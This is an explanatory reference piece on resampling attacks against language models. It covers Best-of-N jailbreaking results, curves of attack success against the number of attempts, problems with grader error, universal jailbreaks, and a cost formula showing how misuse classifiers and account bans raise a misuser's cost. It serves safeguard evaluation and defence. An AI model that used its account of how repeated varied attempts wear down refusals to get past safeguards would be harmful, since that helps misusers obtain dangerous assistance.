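# How model access conditions change the cost of resampling for misuse

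## What is resampling, and which conditions of access affect it?

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces more text. Developers train the leading models to refuse to help with serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and companies that run models on their own servers usually add further checks. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, calls these measures misuse safeguards, meaning technical interventions that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model.

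A model that refuses a request may answer it when the same person asks again. An attempt is one request sent to a model and the one response drawn from it. Resampling means making repeated attempts at the same goal and keeping any that succeed. A misuser is therefore limited largely by the cost of resampling, which depends on how many attempts are needed and how much money, time and risk each one involves.

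The cost of resampling depends heavily on how people can access the model. Some models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters (the numbers set during training), run the model privately and modify it. Others are available only through a hosted API, which sends requests to the provider's servers. The provider sees each request and can refuse it.

### Why the same request gets different answers

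A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Each token affects the ones after it, so small differences near the start of a response tend to grow. For example, a response that happens to begin as a refusal usually continues as one.

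A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If token *i* has score z_i, its probability at temperature T is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a response can begin with only two tokens, one that refuses and one that answers, and that at temperature T = 1 the refusing token is 100 times as likely. Changing the temperature raises this ratio to the power 1/T, so it becomes 10,000 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 10 to 1 at T = 2. Higher temperatures make text more varied but can also make it less coherent (Larsen, 2025, *The Instability of Safety*), and an incoherent answer is of little use.

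Hosted services often give different responses to the same request even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the service is, changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. This can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

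Wording acts more directly because rewording a request changes the scores themselves. A model may almost always refuse one version of a question but refuse another much less often. Resampling covers both sending the same text repeatedly and sending a series of altered versions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak works on many different harmful requests without new search, so the misuser can search once and reuse the result, which lowers the cost per request.

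### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a safeguard fails on 1 attempt in 100 (p = 0.01), the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A 90% chance takes 230 attempts, since ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) is 229.1, and a 99% chance takes 459. When p is small, the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance is close to 2.3 divided by p. Cutting p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore raises the number a misuser needs about tenfold, to about 2,300. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how much time and money each attempt takes.

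Both assumptions can fail. First, p differs between requests. Researchers usually report an attack success rate at N (ASR@N), which is the share of a set of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If half the requests in a set have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0, the average p is 0.01, but ASR@100 is about 43%, not the 63% expected if every request had p = 0.01. It can't exceed 50%, however many attempts are made. Extrapolating from an average p can therefore badly overstate how often repeated attempts succeed, and how closely real models follow the simple curve has to be measured.

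Attempts can also stop being independent because someone reacts to them. If a provider closes an account after 20 attempts, the formula gives that account an 18% chance of success at p = 0.01, and the remaining 210 attempts have to be made elsewhere.

### Refusals and poor answers

An attempt can fail because the model refuses or a check outside the model blocks the exchange. It can also fail because the model complies but gives an answer that is wrong, vague or missing a step. Larsen sorts responses into refusals, partial answers that give limited information with caveats, and full compliance, but a fully compliant response can still be mistaken. The misuser needs a usable answer, one that is harmful, correct and complete enough for the purpose.

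The chance of success per attempt, p, is a × q, where a is the chance that an answer gets through and q is the chance that an answer, once given, is usable. If a model answers one time in five and one answer in twenty is usable, p is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the misuser again needs 230 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Removing every refusal raises a to 1 and p to 0.05, which cuts the number of attempts to 45. Even with no safeguards left, a misuser needs many attempts if the model seldom gets the task right. A more capable model raises q, so it can be hard to tell whether a weak model without refusals or a strong model with them would take fewer attempts.

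The two failures also differ in how easily the misuser can spot them. A simple program can detect and discard refusals, but a wrong answer may look just like a right one. Code is often easy to check by running it, but instructions for a laboratory procedure are not, and someone without the expertise to judge them may be unable to pick the good answer out of fifty confident ones. Resampling therefore overcomes the problem of wrong answers only to the extent that the misuser can recognise a right one.

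### Why a misuser can afford to fail

Someone who wants a single piece of malicious code or one persuasive fraudulent message needs only one success and can discard the failures. A model that fails 99 times in 100 may therefore be good enough for them, though a business would not keep it for customer service. Repeated attempts work as long as nobody who could intervene learns of the failures and each new try takes little more than waiting.

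Some misuse does not meet those conditions. An automated attack on a live network can alert the defenders the first time it fails, and a faulty chemical procedure can waste materials and weeks of work or injure the user. In such cases, the main expense or risk comes from acting on a response, so drawing more responses helps only if the misuser can tell which ones are good before trying them.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats safeguards as this kind of graded barrier. Members of a red team (testers who play the attacker) try to get a representative set of harmful requests fulfilled. For each tester, the developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled, then adjusts the curves for account bans and other measures that it has assessed separately. The result is an estimate of the effort an attacker needs, which is a suitable measure for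 a barrier that attackers can overcome by persisting.

### The controls a provider can use

A hosted provider can make attempts fewer, more expensive or less private in several ways. A rate limit caps how many requests, or how much text, an account can send in a given period. It slows resampling even if the provider doesn't know what the requests are about.

A misuse classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks or flags those it classifies as harmful. A flag is a record that an attempt looked like misuse. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists other things a provider can monitor, including the model's internal computations and the reasoning that some models write out before answering. After a flag, the provider can log the exchange, filter the content or pass the case to a person.

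Flags can count towards an account ban, which ends a user's access through that account. In an identity check, the provider verifies who the user is before granting access, for instance by means of a government document. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares such checks with the "know your customer" rules that require banks to vet their clients. It adds that a provider has to keep checking whether a user's requests fit the purpose the user declared.

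Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on far fewer examples than the original training used. It can strengthen or remove a model's refusals, so it matters a lot who can do it.

### Four kinds of access

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes seven levels of model access, from models that outsiders cannot use to models released with their weights, training data and code. Four arrangements cover most of what matters for resampling.

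| Access | Who sees the attempts | Who can stop them | Can anyone alter or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | The user alone, on private hardware | Nobody but the user | The user can alter it freely; nobody can recall the copies |
| Open weights run by a third-party host | The host, to the extent that it monitors | The host, on its own service only | The host can withdraw its service; the weights remain available elsewhere |
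| Ordinary hosted API | The provider | The provider | The provider can change or withdraw it; users can fine-tune it only where the provider offers that |
| Vetted access for approved users | The provider, which also knows who the user is | The provider, which can also revoke the approval | As for an ordinary API; the provider may relax some safeguards |

Almost none of the controls described above apply in the first row. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, observes that after release a developer can no longer monitor use, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. Many users rent computers from a cloud company, but that company is poorly placed to intervene. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026),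 automated monitoring is feasible for customers who use a model that the cloud company serves. For those who rent the hardware and run their own model, reading requests without destroying privacy might need new technology, and legal or economic obstacles might still prevent it.

Third-party hosts are an intermediate case, and how much traffic they keep to check for abuse varies by model. Amazon's Bedrock service runs models from many developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the service by default keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged, a rule that exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. AWS can suspend customers who break the terms, whichever model they use, but a customer who loses access to an open-weight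 model can still download the same weights.

The ordinary API gives the provider the most complete set of controls. However, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that this can also override its safeguards.

Vetted access gives approved users a model with fewer safeguards but requires them to identify themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic offered the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a similar scheme for security work, in which approved users remain bound by the company's usage policies. Individual applicants go through a government ID check, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports,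 and OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key. An approved user should meet fewer refusals, so a single attempt is more likely to succeed. But every attempt is tied to a known person or organisation, and an approval is harder to replace than an ordinary account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for organisations, states that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

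One model can pass through several of these arrangements. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Before it published the weights, the company could have restricted access again. Download sites can still remove a published model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined misuser can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

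## How does attack success rise with the number of attempts?

Most research on this question builds on an experiment in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., December 2024). The paper tested eight text models, all of which newer models have since replaced, on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Each model received each request up to 10,000 times, stopping once an attempt succeeded. Before each attempt, small random changes were made to the surface of the text, which stayed readable.

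Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests, or 1 in 159, when asked once in plain form. With varied attempts, its attack success rate was 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000. Returns diminished quickly, with the last 9,900 attempts adding less than the first 100. GPT-4o reached 89% at 10,000 attempts. A run of up to 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and succeeded on about half of the requests. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of the plain requests and reached 50% at 10,000 varied attempts.

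A misuser would probably get less than these figures suggest. The researchers counted a response as a success if it gave any information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. They report that most successes were comprehensive, but they did not test whether the answers were correct. The experiment therefore mainly measured how often an answer gets through (a), and to a much lesser extent how often that answer is usable (q).

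The experiment also had no account bans. At 10,000 attempts for each of 159 requests, a full run could involve 1.59 million attempts on one model, nearly all of them plainly harmful. An ordinary customer who sent them could collect many flags. The researchers also switched off an optional safety filter on the Gemini models, because an attacker would do the same. The results therefore show how models respond to repeated attempts, but not how many attempts a provider would allow.

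### Repeating a request and varying it

Resending an unchanged request worked much less well than varying it. Hughes and colleagues compared 500 unchanged attempts at each request with 500 varied ones, using a temperature of 1 for the unchanged attempts. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, varied attempts succeeded on between 24% and 68% of requests, which was 3.5 to 22 times the rate for unchanged ones. Unchanged attempts must therefore have succeeded on roughly 3% to 19% of requests. At a temperature of zero, 500 unchanged attempts did hardly better than one.

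Rewording a request changes p, the probability that an attempt succeeds, so varied attempts have many chances to find a version that the model refuses less reliably. This also explains why temperature mattered less once the text varied. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the attack success rate (ASR) at 10,000 attempts by only 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

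The gap is smaller on some models. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, with no added defences. With 100 attempts per request, unchanged attempts succeeded on 52 of 100 harmful requests and varied attempts on 89. Repetition alone can therefore be enough against a weakly protected model.

Zhang and colleagues also found an error in their own set-up that could affect any experiment of this kind. In one part of it, they sent identical text to a model running at a temperature of zero with a fixed random seed. The hundred responses were genuine but differed only because of hardware batching, so they amounted to one attempt repeated a hundred times. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the tests. They now recommend checking for this error by dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number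 of attempts. In their corrected runs, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio does not always mean the experiment is faulty, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same stock refusal also produces identical responses.

Attempts can be far from independent even when they differ. A misuse classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text will block every copy of a request if it blocks the first. The N in the formulas should therefore count only independent attempts, which may be far fewer than the requests sent.

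### How often a successful prompt works again

Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had produced a harmful response and sent each one 100 more times. The prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average, with rates of 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some prompts that usually fail had evidently succeeded the first time by chance. The researchers looked for patterns that distinguished the successful variations but found no significant ones, so they concluded that the method exploits randomness and does not discover reliable weaknesses.

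For a misuser, though, 30% is much better than the success rate at the start of the search. If a particular prompt kept a 30% chance on every attempt, seven more attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one further answer, which helps if the first answer turns out to be wrong. But prompts varied widely around the average. At a temperature of zero, most either kept working or almost never worked again.

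### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that a simple equation described most of their results:

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to each model. Because ASR is below 1, −log(ASR) is positive, and it shrinks towards zero as ASR approaches 1. The equation is a power law, so multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies −log(ASR) by a fixed factor. Plotting −log(ASR) against N gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The constant b, which sets the slope of that line, was similar across many of the models, while a varied considerably.

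ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises slowly, from 41% at N = 100 to 78% at N = 10,000. A curve through these two points has b ≈ 0.28 and a ≈ 3.2, using natural logarithms, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. The curve gives 62% at 1,000 attempts and 75% at 6,000, close to the reported 74% for about 6,000. By contrast, if every request had the same p and 41% had succeeded by 100 attempts, the ASR at 1,000 would be 99.5%.

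A better attack can also greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random variations with another known type of jailbreak, 274 attempts were enough to reach the same 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each curve therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, attack and set of requests.

To test whether the equation could predict results, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the ASR at 10,000. For text, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for models whose final ASR was high, so a developer who relied on the forecasts could underestimate the risk. The test also covered only a tenfold extrapolation, and a misuser with private hardware might make many more than 10,000 attempts.

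### Why the average follows a power law

Average attack success grows slowly because some requests are far harder than others. If each attempt at a single request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues plotted each request from the Best-of-N experiment separately and found that its failure rate did fall exponentially. The power law appeared only in the average over requests. The same pattern appears when models make repeated attempts at mathematics problems.

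Suppose a third of the requests have a per-attempt success probability of p = 0.1, a third have p = 0.01 and a third have p = 0.001. Ten attempts succeed on most of the easy group and few of the others, for an ASR of 25%. After 100 attempts, nearly all of the easy group and most of the middle group have succeeded, and the ASR is 58%. After 1,000 it is 88%, and almost all of the remaining requests belong to the hardest group. With each tenfold increase in attempts, most of the new successes come from the next-hardest group.

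Real sets of requests have a continuous spread of difficulty. After N attempts, the requests that have never succeeded are mainly those whose chance of success per attempt, p, is below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below some small value x is proportional to x^b, then the share that has never succeeded after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−b), which is a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, for large N and under mild conditions, this share follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Only the hardest requests determine the exponent, because the easier ones have already succeeded.

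This also explains why, in the Best-of-N data, attack success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every request succeeded on that model within the permitted attempts, so no group of extremely hard requests slowed the rise in the average.

Other results confirm that some requests are much harder than others. On Gemma-2-9B without added defences, Zhang and colleagues found that 4.28% of varied attempts succeeded. If every request had the same 4.28% chance on each attempt, about 99% of requests would have succeeded within 100 attempts, but only 62% did. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts they took and found similar rankings on most models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. The differences between requests are therefore not just chance.

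Developers can also deliberately make a model harder to jailbreak on some subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that testers took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting particular subjects. The average attack success over a broad set of requests can therefore be a poor estimate of success on the few that a developer worries about most.

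### A formula for unequal difficulty

In January 2026 researchers published a way to calculate the curve from the spread of difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Its density is

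f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where α and β are positive numbers that set its shape, and B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β) makes the total probability equal 1. The gamma function, Γ, extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole numbers.

A request with success chance p remains unanswered after N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over all requests means multiplying it by the density and integrating. The extra factor simply adds N to the exponent of (1 − p), so the integral has the same form as before, with β + N in place of β. The expected share of requests still unanswered is

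B(α, β+N) / B(α, β) = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

When N is large, the second ratio is close to N^(−α). This gives

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] N^(−α)

When ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so this matches the equation Hughes and colleagues had fitted, with b = α and a = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β).

With α = 0.5 and β = 5, the average p is α/(α+β) = 0.5/5.5, or about 9%, which is also the ASR at one attempt. About a quarter of the requests have p below 1 in 100, and about 2.5% have p below 1 in 10,000. The table compares this set with one in which every request has p = 0.09.

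| Attempts per request | ASR, unequal difficulty (α = 0.5, β = 5) | ASR, every request at p = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 43% | 61% |
| 100 | 79% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 98% | Almost 100% |

The two sets of requests have the same attack success rate when each request is attempted once. Reaching a 98% success rate takes 42 attempts per request in the set where all requests are equally difficult, and about 12,000 in the set where difficulty varies.

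The approximate formula works only for larger N. In this example Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) is 2.18, so at N = 1 the formula gives an impossible ASR of −118%. One remedy at N = 1 is to use the average p directly. Feng and colleagues also give a correction that replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which is N + 4.75 here. The corrected formula gives 9% at N = 1 and 79% at N = 100.

A smaller α means more extremely hard requests and slower progress at large N. Cutting the unanswered share to a tenth takes 10^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is 100 times as many at α = 0.5 and 10,000 times as many at α = 0.25. (One passage in the paper has this the other way round, but the paper's own formula contradicts it.)

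Under the Beta distribution, each failure also lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. If the first n attempts at a request have all failed, the distribution for its p becomes Beta(α, β + n), and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + n). In the example, that chance starts at 1 in 11 and falls to about 1 in 200 after 100 failures and 1 in 2,000 after 1,000, because repeated failure is evidence that the request is hard. A misuser who would accept any of several answers can switch to easier requests, but one who needs a particular answer may have to keep trying as the chance of success falls.

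### Forecasting from a small number of attempts

Feng and colleagues tested the method with the same 159 HarmBench requests, three kinds of attack, two models and two automatic graders. They made 100 attempts per request, estimated α from the number of successes on each, and forecast the ASR at 1,000 attempts. Their preferred version starts from the measured ASR at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)(n/N)^α

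The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which takes the observed success rate on each request as its true p, was off by 12.04 points. Its weakness is that it estimates p as zero for a request with no successes in 100 attempts. The real p might be 1 in 500, which would give the request an 86% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, the actual ASR at 1,000 attempts was 92.6%. The simple method forecast 77.2% and the Beta method 89.4%.

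The calculation can also be reversed to estimate how many attempts a misuser would need to reach a given ASR. From 200 attempts per request, the researchers estimated that one attack on Llama-3.1-8B would reach 95% ASR after 466 attempts, and it took 484. For another attack on the same model, they estimated 382 attempts, and it took 320.

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, the random variations from the Best-of-N experiment did worse than a more sophisticated attack at one attempt but better by 15. A developer who tests each attack only once may therefore prepare for the wrong one. The estimates of α and β apply only to the requests, model, attack and grader that produced them.

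### Does the power law hold?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) suggests that the share of harmful requests still unanswered after N attempts follows a power law only approximately. Biroli ran up to 10,000 varied attempts on each of 400 harmful requests, using open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and measured the local exponent at each N. This exponent is the rate at which the unanswered share falls on logarithmic axes. It would be constant under a power law, but it rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

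The Beta formula also starts with a low exponent, so the rise at small N is not evidence against it. In the worked example, the exponent is about 0.15 at N = 2 and approaches 0.5 later. At large N, the Beta exponent should level off, but the exponent in Biroli's data did not. Biroli explains this with a distribution in which the logarithm of p is roughly bell-shaped across requests. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution, so the unanswered share falls faster and faster as N grows.

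Biroli then fitted both kinds of curve to results from up to 100 varied versions of each request and extrapolated to 10,000. For two Qwen models, Biroli's estimates of the unanswered share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta formula. Errors from a simple power law ranged from a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the grader.

This hardly affects the ASR when almost every request has already succeeded, since doubling the unanswered share might only mean a change from 1% to 2%. It matters much more for estimating how many attempts the hardest requests will take. A rising exponent means that these requests succeed after fewer attempts than a fixed exponent would predict. This fits the earlier finding that power-law forecasts were too low for the models with the highest success rates.

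Researchers also disagree about whether growth can become exponential. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) report in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adding an adversarial injection to the prompt can turn slow polynomial growth into exponential growth. Biroli saw a similar change without an injection and attributes it to the limited number of test requests. Once every request except the hardest has almost certainly succeeded, the average follows the hardest request's exponential curve, much as the example with three groups does after 1,000 attempts. When Biroli analysed random subsets of the requests, the change came at a later N in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. This explanation accounts for the pattern in Biroli's data, but it does not rule out a real change in the attacks that Halder and colleagues studied.

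Biroli's evidence comes from small models. Most runs also varied the requests in a way that requires access to the weights, although a check with ordinary text variations gave the same general pattern. The theory does not cover attacks that use earlier responses to choose the next attempt.

Success curves cannot show what happens with requests much harder than those researchers have measured. If a request fails 10,000 times in a row, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on its p is about 3 in 10,000. Its true p could be 1 in 10,000, 1 in a billion or zero. If it is 1 in 10,000, another 23,000 attempts would give a 90% chance of success, but if it is 1 in a billion or zero, a misuser could send millions more without succeeding.

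### How grading errors build up

An experiment with a million responses needs an automatic grader, and even a small error rate matters when researchers count a request as broken after a single apparent success. Suppose a grader wrongly marks 1 harmless response in 1,000 as harmful. The chance of at least one such mistake on a given request is 10% over 100 attempts, 63% over 1,000, and more than 99.99% over 10,000. At 10,000 attempts per request, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on nearly every request.

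Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by reading every response their grader flagged. But their searches stopped at an apparent success, so a false positive could end a search that would have succeeded later. They attribute the flattening of the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this. Grading errors can therefore make the measured success rate too high before human review and too low after it.

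Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much the choice of grader matters. They sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. They then applied three tests to the responses:

| How the researchers judged success | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
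| A trained classifier | 80% |
| A language model scoring how specific and convincing the answer was | 50% |

One of the researchers read the responses and put the success rate at about 42%, though this was an informal judgement without fixed criteria. Some of the responses that passed the weaker tests were incoherent text containing words from the request. Bad grading does not fully explain the increase, since a single attempt at the same 50 requests had scored zero on all three tests. But the apparent success rate was half as high under the strictest grader. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate that grader independently or repeat the whole experiment, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

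Biroli found a similar gap between two widely used graders. On the same responses from Qwen models, one flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. In a human audit of 500 responses from the smaller model, reviewers who did not know the graders' verdicts confirmed 14% of the first grader's flags as harmful and 79% of the second's. They also judged 3% of the responses that neither grader had flagged to be harmful, so automatic graders can miss successful attacks as well as report false ones.

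Misusers who automate their search face the same problem. If only 14% of flagged responses are actually harmful, someone has to read about seven to find one. Even a harmful response may be too vague to use. Zhang and colleagues graded successful responses by severity after attacks on three models protected by a published defence. At least one attempt succeeded on 67, 22 and 15 of the 100 requests respectively, but only 24, 8 and 1 of the requests yielded operationally useful details. They did not check whether those details would work in practice, so the share of usable answers could be lower.

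### Results on more recent models

Developers' reports are often hard to compare with these curves. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same chance of getting through, a misuser would need 26 independent attempts for a 90% chance of an answer from Astra and 5 from Sol. If Astra instead always answered the same 8.5% of requests and always refused the rest, resampling would not help. Astra's refusal rate is consistent with both cases. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 states that the model cooperates with misuse less than any other the company tested, but this ranking also does not show how quickly cooperation grows with repeated attempts.

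Some recent tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as writing code or operating a computer, measured attack success at several attempt counts. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63.0% at a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% at ten attempts and 99% at a hundred. Unequal difficulty would produce a gap like the one at a hundred attempts, but the attackers also adapted as they went, so their attempts were not independent. When the same model operated a computer with extended reasoning, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts.

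Many of these tests measure prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Success in them therefore does not necessarily mean that a user could get harmful help. In a March 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published prompt injection results for between 1 and 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, while OpenAI had published none for GPT-5.2 and Google none for Gemini 3.

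The independent study *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) directly tested more recent models for misuse, using 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts. Three models voted on every apparent success, which should remove many of the false alarms a single grader would raise. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most successes came from adaptive attacks, which use the response to one attempt to improve the next. The strongest of these succeeded against Opus 4.8 on more than 11% of requests.

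Adaptive attacks can raise p during the search, whereas all the formulas above assume it stays constant. If a misuser starts at p = 0.001 and learns enough from 50 failures to raise it to 0.05, another 45 attempts give a 90% chance of success, for a total of 95. At the original p, reaching 90% would take about 2,300 attempts. An experiment that tests only random variations could therefore overestimate how many attempts a skilled misuser needs.

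One search can also produce a jailbreak that works on many requests. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as ones that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. It found them for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at under $300 per model, but not for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. ASR@N counts attempts separately for each request, so it doesn't account for the attempts saved by reusing a jailbreak.

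## What makes up the cost of one usable answer?

Suppose each attempt costs one cent and one attempt in 100 gives a usable answer. A misuser then needs 100 attempts on average and pays $1 per answer. In general, if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the average number needed is 1/p, so a price of c per attempt gives an average cost of c/p.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, used this ratio to compare models on ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and science questions. Their results show that a cheap attempt does not always mean a cheap answer. On problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, a correct answer cost $2.03 on average with o3-mini and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4o mini charged less per token. (Both figures assume that a human expert solves any problem for which the model would cost more.)

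### A formula for hosted access

The ratio c/p leaves out misuse classifiers and account bans. The formulas below, which are this reference's own, add them in the simplest way. For a hosted API, the expected cost of one usable answer is

(c + fA/k) / (p(1 − b))

where

- c is the price of an attempt, including the cost of checking its output
- f is the chance that an attempt draws a flag
- k is the number of flags an account survives before the provider closes it
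- A is the cost of a new account
- p is the chance that the model gives a usable answer
- b is the chance that a classifier stops that answer.

Until now, p has covered everything that could make an attempt fail. Here it covers only the model's failures, and b is the share of otherwise usable answers that the classifier blocks. That share can differ greatly from the share of all attempts that the classifier blocks.

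The numerator is the average cost of an attempt. If an account costs A and lasts for k flags, each flag uses up A/k of its value. An attempt draws a flag with probability f, so flags add fA/k to the average cost. The denominator is the probability that an attempt produces a usable answer that the classifier lets through, so getting one such answer takes 1/(p(1 − b)) attempts on average. Failed attempts may draw more flags than successful ones, but the formula still holds as long as f is the average over all attempts.

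The following example uses invented numbers: p = 0.01, b = 0.9, c = $0.01, f = 0.5, k = 5 and A = $20.

| Controls in place | Cost per attempt | Average number of attempts | Cost per usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and bans | $2.01 | 1,000 | $2,010 |
| Bans only | $2.01 | 100 | $201 |
| Classifier only | $0.01 | 1,000 | $10 |
| Neither | $0.01 | 100 | $1 |

With both controls, the misuser is flagged 500 times and loses 100 accounts on average. The accounts cost $2,000 and the attempts cost $10. Bans alone raise the total cost 201-fold, and the classifier alone raises it tenfold. Together they raise it 2,010-fold, because the misuser needs more attempts to get past the classifier and bans make each attempt more expensive.

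The "bans only" row applies only if flags come from somewhere other than the classifier, such as a later review of logs. If the classifier is the only source of flags, switching it off also ends the bans, and the cost drops to $1.

The cost is most sensitive to b when b is high. Raising b from 0 to 0.5 doubles the cost, as does raising it from 0.98 to 0.99. A small error in measuring b for a strong classifier can therefore cause a large error in the estimated cost.

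These figures are averages, so a misuser may need more or fewer attempts. Someone who spends $2,010 in this example has about a 63% chance of getting at least one usable answer. Reaching a 90% chance takes about 2,300 attempts and $4,600.

### Where the accounting comes from

Security researchers first counted costs in this way for image classifiers. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) studies attackers who query a hosted classifier many times to find a slightly altered image that it mislabels. The provider closes an account as soon as it detects an attack, and opening a new one requires something like a valid credit card or phone number. The paper therefore measures the attacker's cost by the number of detections before the attack succeeds. The most effective attack triggered 97 detections, so it would use up 97 accounts. This is the case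 where k = 1 in the formula above.

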